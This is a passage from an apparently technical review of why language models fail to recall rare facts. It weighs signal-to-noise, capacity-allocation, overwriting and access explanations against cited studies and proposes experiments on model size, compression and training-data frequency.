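| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
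| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall 26% of them, and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalls 58% of these facts and GPT-5 recalls 64%. The models trained to think recall 40% to 65% of such facts when they think.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, because encoding requires passing only one test out of two, while knowledge requires passing four out of four. A model that passed each of the six tests 85% of the time, independently of the others, would encode 98% of the facts and know only 52%. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller. Even so, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only 65%. With direct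 questions alone, its measured failure rate on encoded facts would be 17% instead of 35%.

Calderon and Yona's figures for the Gemma models suggest that larger models are better at recalling the facts they encode. The share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and Yona nevertheless conclude that a larger model encodes more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them. The number of encoded facts that a model can't recall also rises with size, but only because larger models encode so many more.

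### Rare and popular facts

To see how popularity affects each step, Calderon and Yona compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
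| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model directly recalls about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the gap would shrink only from 24 points to 21. Ten of the 13 models had a larger gap in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, which had not encoded many of the rare facts.

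The small gap in encoding doesn't mean that rarity has little effect on it. Gemini 3 Pro fails the encoding test on 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, a ratio of 11, while its recall failures are only 2.4 times as common for rare facts. Encoding is so close to 100% that even a large relative difference amounts to a few points. (The ratio of 11 is imprecise, since it comes from roughly 24 rare facts and two popular ones.)

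"Rare" is also a relative term here. Calderon and Yona wanted facts that even small models were likely to have encoded, so they took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia when choosing training data, and many other websites copy it. The finding that large models encode nearly all of these facts may therefore not extend to facts that appear on a single obscure page.

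### Does the article give the answer away?

A model could pass the encoding test without having stored the fact if it could guess the answer from the preceding text. Calderon and Yona had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose facts under two rules that are hard to satisfy together. The text had to narrow the answer down to one entity without making that answer easy to infer.

Some examples in the instructions for the first rule are easy to guess. One is a biography of a country singer that stops at "Sixteen of his singles have charted on", where the answer is the Hot Country Songs chart. A later step told the model to reject answers that could be guessed from general knowledge, which should have removed many such cases.

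Given the same text, Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers can't have been obvious. But larger models are better at guessing, and a model can still make a simple inference with thinking turned off. The facts that failed the encoding test give some indication of how often guesses succeed. With thinking on, the models recalled about 5% to 20% of these facts from the questions alone, which contain fewer clues than the article. However, some of these facts may have been encoded after all.

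Gemini 3 Pro would have stored most rare facts even if it could often guess the ones it hadn't. If it could guess 20% of the answers it had not stored, its encoding rate of 94.5% for rare facts would mean that it had stored 93% of them. If it could guess half, it would have stored 89%. The guessing rate would have to be around 80% for the stored share to fall below three quarters. Calderon and Yona didn't measure the guessing rate, which they could have done with facts the models had never seen.

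These results count against the capacity-allocation and overwriting accounts of why the largest models fail on rare Wikipedia facts, because both accounts imply that the facts aren't in the weights. Both remain plausible for smaller models, which fail the encoding test on many facts. Gemma 3 27B still fails it on 23% of facts.

### A weak signal or a missing cue?

The signal-to-noise account can explain these results if we add the effect of cues. In the theory of Smith and colleagues, the reading for a concept depends on its stored strength and on interference, but not on the question, so recall should be the same however we ask. In an associative memory, by contrast, every cue linked to an answer adds to its signal. If n cues each contribute a signal s and independent noise of typical size σ, the total signal is ns and the total noise is √n·σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

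√n · s/σ

so four cues double it. With a thousand possible answers and Gaussian noise, doubling the ratio from 2 to 4 raises the chance of success from 12% to 76%. An article that mentions the band, its city, its founding year and its other members could therefore bring out a fact that a short question doesn't. Thinking could work in the same way, with the model supplying the extra cues itself.

A much weaker signal would still usually fail, because four cues raise a ratio of 0.5 only to 1, which gives a 2% chance of success. This could explain why thinking recovers 73% of Gemini 3 Pro's recall failures on popular facts but only 55% of those on rare facts. The gain in percentage points is larger for rare facts (20.1 against 11.3), but rare facts also have more failures to recover.

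On this view, encoding and recall are two thresholds on one scale of signal strength, and an "encoded" fact is one that a strong cue can lift above the noise. The Gemma results partly fit this. The odds that a model passes the encoding test are 6.5 times the odds of direct recall at 4 billion parameters, and 5.7 times at both 12 billion and 27 billion, which is consistent with the article giving these three models about the same boost. But the factor is 18 for Gemma 3 1B and 20 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a constant boost can't explain all the results.

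According to the access account, recall depends on how closely the question resembles the text from which the model learned the fact. Popular facts appear in many forms, so most questions resemble one of them. A rare fact may appear in only one article, and a model could store it firmly but still fail to recall it when the question doesn't resemble that article.

The best evidence for this is the difference in recall between direct and reverse questions. Both concern the same fact in the same model, so model size and the fact's frequency can't explain why GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of encoded facts in one direction and 74% in the other. Thinking cuts this gap from nine points to two. A defender of the theory could reply that the two directions are separate associations, each with its own frequency, and that articles about bands name their bassists more often than articles about bassists name their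 bands. The theory would then need a frequency for each direction of each fact, which a count of publications can't provide.

Calderon and Yona argue that models store the link in both directions, because they can recognize the answer to a reverse question. In multiple-choice tests with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. But the options include the band's name, so the model can check it using the association from band to bassist. Having only four candidates also makes the task much easier. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the chance of success is about 82% with four candidates and 12% with a thousand.

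Calderon and Yona ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to the article's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. This is evidence against a strong form of the access account, in which recall depends on repeating the original phrases. But the tests compared overall success rates, so they could have missed individual facts that a model recalled with only one of the wordings, if the gains and losses cancelled out.

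The conversation before a question can affect the answer far more. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first checked that a model could answer a question in two wordings, then gave it false corrections until it accepted a wrong answer. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B again with the full conversation in its context, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. When the context held only the original question and a neutral reply, it answered correctly in 42. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable. This shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove a fact is missing, but user pressure caused the errors here, not the rarity of the facts.

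### Models of equal size

Training after pretraining can also change recall without changing a model's size. In the test by Smith and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.607 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.446, although the fitted formula predicts the same score for both. In the formula, a drop that large corresponds to making the model 2.8 times smaller.

On Li's short factual questions, these two models differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point, so Llama 3.3 doesn't seem to have much less factual knowledge overall. It may have lost some references, or it may be worse at listing them on request. If the two models share their pretraining, as is generally believed, their difference on references must come from later training.

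Later training can improve recall too. Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.703 against the base model's 0.638, a gain equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase in size. Fine-tuning probably taught the model few new references, so much of the gain likely came from better use of what it had already stored. The base model was also at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to follow instructions like those in the prompt. In Li's test, NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, was as accurate as the trend predicts for a model with about 490 billion parameters.

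A model may also decline to give a fact it could recall. In Li's benchmark, "I don't know" scores zero, like a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8, and Li attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals. Access in this broader sense depends on how often a model refuses to answer as well as on the strength of its memory.

### How much thinking helps

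The large gains that Calderon and Yona found don't appear in every model. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, and accuracy was higher with thinking in 18 of them. The average change was a gain of 2.3 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, and Li attributes most of the losses across models to more frequent refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, slightly more than the average gain from a tenfold increase in size.

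Thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and didn't help in the most obscure of the seven tiers. This fits the idea that thinking helps models retrieve facts but can't supply ones they never stored. Thinking still helped with quite obscure facts, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 16.5% to 46.4% in the second most obscure tier.

Thinking had mixed effects on references in the test by Smith and colleagues:

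| Models | Quality without thinking | Quality with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.227 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.285 | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 0.754 | 0.626 |

The comparison between V3 and R1 is flawed because they are different models, although both have 671 billion parameters. The Qwen comparisons use the same model in two modes, but the thinking versions ran at their default settings instead of temperature 0, so some of the decline could come from more random token choices.

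Calderon and Yona considered three ways thinking might help. It could make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It could let a model work out the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model retrieve a fact it has stored. They ruled out variety as the main reason for models trained to think, because these models also became more consistent, answering more questions correctly in nearly all eight attempts. Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

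It is harder to distinguish inferring an answer from retrieving a stored one. Thinking helped much more with encoded facts than with others, as we would expect if it aids retrieval. But a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, as Calderon and Yona acknowledge. They favor retrieval as the explanation because each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning. This is reasonable, but a model can still use related facts to narrow down the possibilities.

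### When a popular fact displaces a rare one

A model can also miss the right answer because one particular wrong answer is stronger. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term knowledge overshadowing for cases in which one part of a question dominates the rest. In an example from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when it should have named a famous singer in North Korea. DeepSeek V3 attributed Yi Tay's *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws, and a reference with that mistake would look plausible.

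Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with two groups of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. Let RR be the rate at which a model gives the popular group's answer to the popular group's prompts, where it is right. Let HR be the rate at which it gives the same answer to the rare group's prompts, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR/RR

They found that R follows the same kind of formula for each of three quantities x:

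R = a · log(x/x₀)

The three quantities are relative popularity, relative length and model size, and each has its own constants a and x₀. Relative popularity is the number of popular statements divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length is the length of the whole prompt divided by that of its distinctive part. For example, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has a relative length of 7, because it has seven words and only "singer" is distinctive. A tenfold increase in any of the three quantities adds a fixed amount to R.

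To measure these effects without interference from what models had already learned, Zhang and colleagues trained models on statements made of random tokens. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and there were 2 to 100 times as many popular statements as rare ones. The researchers then used the fitted formulas to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. In one of these tasks, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the error was to place the Istanbul event in Dubai. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%.

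This competition differs from the general noise in the theory of Smith and colleagues. They cite the law as background, but their theory has no term for this competition. Suppose a simple memory represents each prompt as the sum of its tokens' vectors. Two prompts that share four of their five tokens overlap by about 0.8, however many dimensions the model has, whereas two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.03. If five popular statements have the same answer, they add 5 × 0.8 = 4 to its score, while a single rare statement adds 1 to the score of the correct answer. The popular answer scores higher, and adding dimensions doesn't help. To recall the rare fact, the model has to learn to give more weight to the distinctive token.

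Even a fact that isn't rare can be hard to recall if a similar fact is more common, so two equally frequent facts can have very different chances of recall. Li found a similar pattern among computer scientists. Models recognized 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unusual names, after Li controlled for citation counts. Part of the difference may arise because a question about a shared name is ambiguous. Li flagged 59 of the 345 researchers for this reason, but the comparison appears to include them.

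The most puzzling result is that overshadowing got worse in larger models, even though their noise floor should be lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so merge rare facts into popular patterns. Their mathematical argument explains the effects of popularity and length, but not size. In tests on real facts, larger models recall more of the rare ones, so any increase in overshadowing must be smaller than the benefits of size.

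Overshadowed facts can still be in the weights. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that hides the distinctive part of a prompt and checks which answers the model still considers likely. For a candidate answer y, the full prompt X and the shortened prompt X′, it computes

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

An answer gets a high score if the word "singer" makes it much more likely, and a low score if it is likely with or without that word, as Kim Jong Un is. Using this score on the random-token statements raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without changing its weights. For many of these statements, the model had stored the right answer but ranked a more popular one above it.

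## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

The four accounts make different predictions about six experiments:

| Experiment | Signal-to-noise | Capacity allocation | Overwriting | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model ten times larger | The threshold frequency falls by a factor that depends on β_s and γ_e (3.2 at the reference values) | It falls more than tenfold (about 19 times) | It falls by a factor that depends on how much less the model forgets | The model also answers more questions about facts that smaller models had already stored |
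| Add unrelated facts, with the same exposures for each old fact | Every old fact becomes harder to read out, and weak ones fail first | Nothing changes until space runs out, then whole facts disappear | Old facts may fade faster between exposures | No change |
| Keep frequency the same but widen the gaps between exposures | No change | No change | Recall falls | No change |
| Add a popular related fact instead of a popular unrelated one | Same effect | Same effect | More forgetting, if both facts change the same weights | More errors, which a better cue corrects |
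| Measure signal and interference in activations | Their ratio predicts recall | Facts below the threshold leave no signal | The signal appears after an exposure, then fades | The signal is strong even when the answer is wrong |
| Lower the precision or prune the model | Facts with weak signals fail first | Recall depends on the remaining storage | No clear prediction | Strong cues recover many lost answers |

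Several of these accounts can be true together. Interference may make space scarce, while the value of each fact decides how training divides it. Overwriting could be how training removes the facts an ideal learner would leave out. The access account applies only to facts stored in the weights, so it can explain some of a model's failures while another account explains the rest.

The accounts conflict on whether a given fact's trace in a given model is weak, missing or strong. An average over a whole topic mixes all three cases, so the experiments have to follow individual facts.

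### The threshold frequency and model size

In both the signal-to-noise and capacity-allocation accounts, the threshold frequency f* falls as a power of model size, but the powers differ:

| Basis | What "frequency" means | Exponent | A tenfold larger model reaches items rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise formula with γ_e = β_s = 1 | Appearances of a concept | −0.5 | 3.2 |
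| Storage theory, from the loss on web text | Appearances of a fact | −1.28 | 19 |
| Measurement on invented biographies | Appearances of a fact | −1.15 | 14 |
| Fit to scholarly references | Publications on a topic | −3.2 | 1,650 |

The last exponent looks incompatible with the others, but it comes from a fit to the number of references, which is not the same as how often a fact appears. If a fact's frequency grows as S^δ, that fit becomes f* ∝ P^(−3.2δ). The exponent is then −0.5 for δ = 0.16 and −1.28 for δ = 0.40, so the data of Smith and colleagues fit either theory.

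Counting appearances directly would remove δ from the comparison, but β_s would still be unknown. The signal-to-noise exponent is −γ_e/(2β_s), which equals −1.15 if γ_e is 1 and β_s is 0.43. Gu and colleagues' measurement on biographies therefore doesn't rule out the signal-to-noise account.

The two theories can even become the same. Suppose a model stores the K most common concepts, and only these interfere with one another. If β_s is below 0.41, the sum of their squared strengths grows as K^(1−2zβ_s). The weakest stored concept has a squared strength of K^(−2zβ_s), so the model can just read it out when

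K^(−2zβ_s) ≈ K^(1−2zβ_s)/N_eff

This simplifies to K ≈ N_eff, so f* ∝ N_eff^(−z). With γ_e = 1 and z = 1.23, the exponent is −1.23 whatever the value of β_s. The storage theory gives the same exponent, −z, for text made of equal-sized units. In this case, both theories describe a model that stores the most common concepts, with a fixed number per parameter.

An exponent between −1 and −1.23 would therefore do little to tell the explanations apart. A shallower exponent, such as −0.5, would count against the storage theory, because the loss on web text falls as models grow, so α + 1 must be greater than 1.

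Measuring β_s separately would make the signal-to-noise theory easier to refute. One way is to train a model on invented facts with known frequencies, then add increasing random noise to its weights until it can no longer recall each fact. For facts well above the noise floor, the noise a fact can withstand should be roughly proportional to its signal, so the slope of tolerated noise against frequency on log-log axes estimates β_s. If β_s turned out to be 1 and the threshold exponent −1.15, γ_e would have to be 2.3, but its maximum under the theory is 1.

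Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, added noise of this kind to eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the survival of facts with frequency but reported rank correlations, which don't give the slope.

### Counting facts in open training data

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often an entity has appeared by each stage of training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) did this for countries and pairs of countries at each saved checkpoint of OLMo 2 13B, counting names such as "U.S.A." and "United States" as the same country.

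Counts of this kind predict recall well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall in an OLMo model trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. All four accounts predict such a correlation, so to tell them apart we need to know how the threshold changes between models of different sizes trained on the same data.

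The Pythia models are well suited to this. Between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the threshold should fall by a factor of about 5 if the exponent is −0.5 and 76 if it is −1.28, so even a rough measurement could distinguish the two. The OLMo 2 models are less suitable because the larger and smaller ones had different training budgets.

Deciding what to count is harder. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using the title of the subject's Wikipedia page and at least one other name that redirects to it. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It named José García Castro's sport correctly only when the question called him "Pepillo II". In 23.7% of pairs in a preliminary test on popular and obscure subjects,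 changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B was right.

Accuracy was related to the frequency of the name used and to the total frequency of the entity, which often mattered even after accounting for the name. Different names for an entity therefore seem to give access to some of the same stored knowledge, but one name can be a better cue than another. This supports the access account for facts that a model can give under only one name, although some of the correct answers may be guesses. For example, a model that always answers "actor" will sometimes be right because many people are actors.

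Errors in the counts also bias the exponent, which is the effect of model size divided by the effect of frequency. As with Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, the errors make frequency appear to matter less than it does. They don't affect size in the same way, because the number of parameters is known exactly. The estimated exponent is therefore too large, which makes the storage theory look better than it should.

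Inserting invented facts into ordinary training text avoids this problem. Smith and colleagues call for pretraining experiments that vary concept frequency independently of model capacity. Gu and colleagues did this with biographies, so the main remaining step is to measure β_s in the same models.

### More facts with the same number of exposures

Another experiment would add unrelated facts to the training data while showing each old fact as many times as before. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) varied the number of invented people and the size of the model, and showed each person's biography 100 times. It did this to compare the storage capacity of different architectures, but the same runs could show how recall of facts about a fixed group of people changes as more people are added.

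Invented biographies suit this experiment because the researcher controls exactly how the facts are distributed, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out.

The capacity-allocation account predicts that adding facts won't harm recall of the others until the model is full. At two bits per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters can store about 430,000 biographies of 46 bits each. If it trains only on biographies, going from 100,000 people to 200,000 should not affect its recall of the first 100,000.

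In the signal-to-noise account, doubling the number of equally strong competitors multiplies the noise by √2. For a fact with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the ratio drops to 2.8, and with a thousand possible answers the chance of recall falls from 76% to about 35%. Another doubling lowers it to 12%. But for a fact with a ratio of 10, the same changes would hardly affect the answers. The experiment should therefore include facts of several frequencies and record the probability of the right answer as well as the answer the model gives.

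Extra facts also mean extra training, which could cause overwriting. One way to control for this is to train a second model on the same amount of extra text, but with a few facts repeated many times. The comparison is imperfect because the second model soon learns the repeated facts, which then hardly change its weights, while new facts keep changing the first model's weights.

The closest existing experiment is by Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*. They taught Qwen3-8B to associate random names with digits from 0 to 9 by training a small, adjustable number of added weights. When they increased the number of facts but not the number of added weights, the model made more errors on the facts it had seen. With more added weights, the errors started to rise at a larger number of facts.

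This shows that a model can fail on facts it has seen because it has to store many others. It doesn't show whether the model stores every fact imperfectly or some facts perfectly and others not at all. Wang and colleagues' theory covers both cases. A memory of 160 bits can hold 48 facts without error if each has ten possible answers. If there are 96 facts, a memory that stores 48 and picks answers at random for the rest gets 45% of the 96 wrong. Their formula implies a 26% error rate for a memory that spreads its bits over all 96 as efficiently as possible.

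Average error rises with the number of facts whether the model stores only some facts or spreads its memory evenly across all of them, so the probabilities of individual answers are more informative. If the model stores only some facts, it should be nearly certain of those answers and give the others a probability of about one in ten. If it spreads its memory evenly, most of the right answers should have intermediate probabilities. The experiment also fine-tuned added weights, which may not fill up in the same way as a whole model during pretraining.

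*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) found signs of selection in models trained from scratch. It presented facts about 15,000 invented people both as biographies and as questions with answers, using separate tokens for each format so that the two had to compete for capacity. Models trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts, even though they had seen each one 5,780 times. In models trained on both formats, recall was close to 100% for the questions, and the researchers concluded that the less ambiguous format got more of the capacity.

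The near-perfect result for one format fits uneven allocation better than a loss shared equally by everything in the model. But the signal-to-noise theory can also explain this result, because a clearer format could create a stronger signal. Varying the number of people separately in each format would help, because only competition for space or interference would make biographies harder to recall as the number of questions grows.

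### The spacing of exposures

To isolate overwriting, an experiment has to change when a model sees a fact without changing how often it sees it. Huang and colleagues did this with tasks, and longer gaps between examples led to worse learning. Repeating the experiment with invented facts would show whether longer gaps also hurt learning when one example doesn't help with another.

The experiment should keep the number of exposures, their wording and the surrounding text the same. The exposures should also occur at similar learning rates, since most training schedules reduce the size of updates over time. Every fact needs the same delay between its last exposure and the final test, or the comparison would partly measure how recently the model saw the fact.

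When two exposures are close together, the second teaches the model less because the model has just learned from the first. A test at the end of training can't separate this smaller effect from forgetting during the long gap that follows. Measuring the probability of the answer immediately after each exposure, and again just before the next, would show how much the model learned from each exposure and how much it forgot in between.

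If spacing matters, the signal-to-noise and capacity-allocation accounts are both incomplete, since they depend only on total frequency. But either could still describe what a model can retain after long enough training. If spacing makes no difference for facts, overwriting would be unlikely to explain the difference between rare and common ones.

### A popular related fact

In the simplest signal-to-noise theory, every pair of concepts has the same typical overlap, so a popular fact should interfere as much with an unrelated fact as with a similar one. To test this, researchers could train one model on a rare statement about a singer from an invented town and a popular statement about the town's mayor. They could train a second model on the same rare statement and an equally popular statement about the mayor of another town.

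Zhang and colleagues' experiments on knowledge overshadowing suggest that the related statement would do more damage. Comparing it with the unrelated statement would show how much of the damage comes from similarity rather than from the extra text. The signal-to-noise account could explain greater damage if overlap depended on similarity, but it would then need a measure of similarity as well as of frequency. Since extra dimensions wouldn't remove this kind of overlap, the experiment should include models of several sizes.

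If the model fails on the rare statement, researchers could test whether it still stores the fact. They could give it a stronger cue, such as a long passage about the singer, as in the encoding tests of Calderon and Yona. They could also train the model on the statement again and compare how quickly it learns the old fact and a new one. If it learned the old fact much faster, it had not lost that fact entirely.

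Another way to test access is to change how a model retrieves information without changing its training data. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared Pythia models with Mamba models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text so far. Both families had the same training data and tokens. The 2.8-billion-parameter model from each family answered 3 of 200 short factual questions correctly. Sadi and colleagues concluded that removing attention leaves such failures unchanged.

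As the researchers acknowledge, comparing two models that fail on nearly every question reveals little about differences in recall. On 111 easier facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, Mamba scored higher than Pythia at all five sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba scored 103 and Pythia scored 95. Mamba-790M scored 97, while Pythia-1B scored only 27. Architecture can evidently affect recall even when the data and approximate size are the same. But the families also differ in other parts of their layers and in their training settings, so the gap could come from better storage as well as from better access.

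### Signal and interference inside the model

The most direct test of the signal-to-noise account is to measure both quantities for individual facts. For each fact, we could find a direction in the model's activations that represents the answer. The signal is the average reading along this direction when the answer is right, minus the average when it is wrong. The noise is the standard deviation of the readings for questions to which the answer is wrong. Their ratio then goes into a formula for recall together with frequency and size:

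recall = σ(a · log SNR + b · log f + c · log P + d)

If the theory is right, frequency and size affect recall only through the ratio, so b and c should be close to zero. If b stays large, frequency must also help in some other way, for example by making questions resemble the training text. The measurements should come from the middle layers and from different questions than those used to test recall. In the last layer, the measurements almost determine the answer, so they would predict recall whatever caused the failure.

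Existing studies have measured parts of this. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations in OLMo-7B for which a simple linear map can turn the subject's vector into the answer. It measured causality, or how often an edit based on this map changes the model's answer as intended. Causality correlated more strongly with the frequency of subject–answer pairs (0.82) than ordinary accuracy did (0.74).

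Frequency therefore seems to affect how clearly a model represents a relation. But recall doesn't require a clear linear signal. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet accuracy was 84% and causality was 44%. Measuring along a single direction could underestimate the signal for such facts.

Huang and colleagues also looked for signals in their OLMo models. The comparison task requires models to learn an order of 100 tokens, and in models that had learned the task, they found this order along one direction in the first layer. The order was clearer in larger models and when examples were more frequent, and it correlated strongly with test accuracy. This is a good way to measure signal, but every account except a pure access account predicts the same pattern. Measurements below the threshold would be more useful. A weak but steady signal would favour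 the signal-to-noise account, a signal that fades between exposures would favour overwriting, and no signal would favour capacity allocation.

Wang and Bagci come closest to testing a ratio of signal to noise. They measured each task's margin, the difference between the log-probability of the right answer and that of its strongest competitor, in undamaged models. They then damaged the models and recorded which of 16 tasks failed first. A task should survive as long as its margin exceeds the disturbance. If the amount of damage is proportional to the variance of the disturbance, the damage a task can withstand should grow as its margin raised to the power of 2. The median measured exponent was 1.95.

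Wang and Bagci's result supports the idea that the signal-to-noise ratio governs failure, but the noise came from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that interference from other facts causes errors in an undamaged model. The relation was also much weaker for individual facts. A fact's margin had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 with whether it survived compression, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for the frequency of its answer. This may be partly because the margin was calculated using only a short list of wrong answers. The same damage may also disturb some facts much more than others, in which case the signal alone would be a weak predictor of the ratio.

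### Lower precision and pruning

Compression methods affect a model's capacity differently. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which adds rounding errors but keeps the number of dimensions the same. Pruning removes individual weights, while removing whole neurons or layers also leaves less room for separate directions. Halving a model's effective dimensions raises its noise floor by a factor of 1.41. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves as many bits as that halving but causes much smaller errors.

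How much factual recall survives compression evidently depends on the size of the errors that compression introduces, not just on the number of bits stored. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With weights stored in 2 bits, three quantization methods reduced accuracy on questions about popular and obscure subjects to 1.9% or less. A fourth method, designed for such low precision, kept it at 12.3%.

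Studies differ on which facts fail first. Wu and colleagues found that models kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. The difference was small after 4-bit quantization but large after some kinds of pruning. A model with 5% of its layers removed lost 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about more popular ones. The signal-to-noise account predicts the opposite, although results on a second set of questions were less consistent.

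Wang and Bagci found that rare facts fail first when a model is damaged. They considered only facts that the undamaged model knew, and measured rarity with counts from Dolma, an open collection of training text. For capitals, the number of times the country and capital appeared together had a median correlation of 0.42 with whether the damaged model still recalled the fact. For science questions, the correlation with the answer's frequency was 0.38. The correlation was only 0.08 in a control task where the model just had to copy a code from the prompt.

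They attribute the disagreement to Wu and colleagues' decision to sort the questions by the subject's popularity. Among capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival even when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency had no consistent effect of its own.

Guessing could also explain why rare knowledge seems more robust to compression. Suppose a model answers 10% of obscure questions and 40% of popular ones correctly, and in each group six percentage points come from guessing a common answer. If compression destroys half of the model's real knowledge in each group but doesn't affect its guesses, the model keeps 80% of its accuracy on the obscure questions and 58% on the popular ones, even though it lost the same share of real knowledge in both.

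Guessing also complicates Wang and Bagci's result. When a damaged model gave the wrong capital, that capital was more common than the right answer in 62% to 100% of cases. A model that shifts towards common answers will still get some questions with common answers right, even if it no longer stores the fact. Researchers could separate memory from guessing by comparing facts that have the same answer but appear at different frequencies.

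Two other studies give partial support to the idea that weak knowledge fails first. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still define common words but could no longer define rare ones, though they could still use rare words supplied in the prompt. It also cites a finding that quantization changed a model's least confident answers three to eleven times more often than its confident ones.

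But the effect also depends on the quantization method. In *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025), one method cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at recalling people's native languages from 94% to 39%, while the others hardly changed it. A drop that large under only one method probably reflects damage to particular weights rather than the frequency of the facts.

If rare facts do fail first, this is evidence against a strict version of the capacity-allocation account, in which a model stores each fact completely or not at all. Wang and Bagci tested only facts the model could recall, so under the strict version rarity should have made no difference. A looser version, in which models store common facts more than once, could explain the result. The signal-to-noise account explains it by saying that rare facts have weaker signals, and the overwriting account can do the same if exposures strengthen a fact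 gradually.

Compressing a trained model can't show how training would have used a smaller capacity, because the facts are stored before the capacity shrinks and aren't rearranged afterward. A better experiment would train models from scratch with different numbers of weights and different precision, such as one billion weights of 8 bits and two billion of 4 bits. Researchers would first measure how many equally common facts each model can store, and adjust the sizes until the capacities match. They would then train new models of those sizes on facts of unequal frequency. The capacity-allocation account predicts the same threshold frequency for both models, provided they are equally good at predicting ordinary text. The signal-to-noise account allows the thresholds to differ if one model has more effective dimensions than the other.
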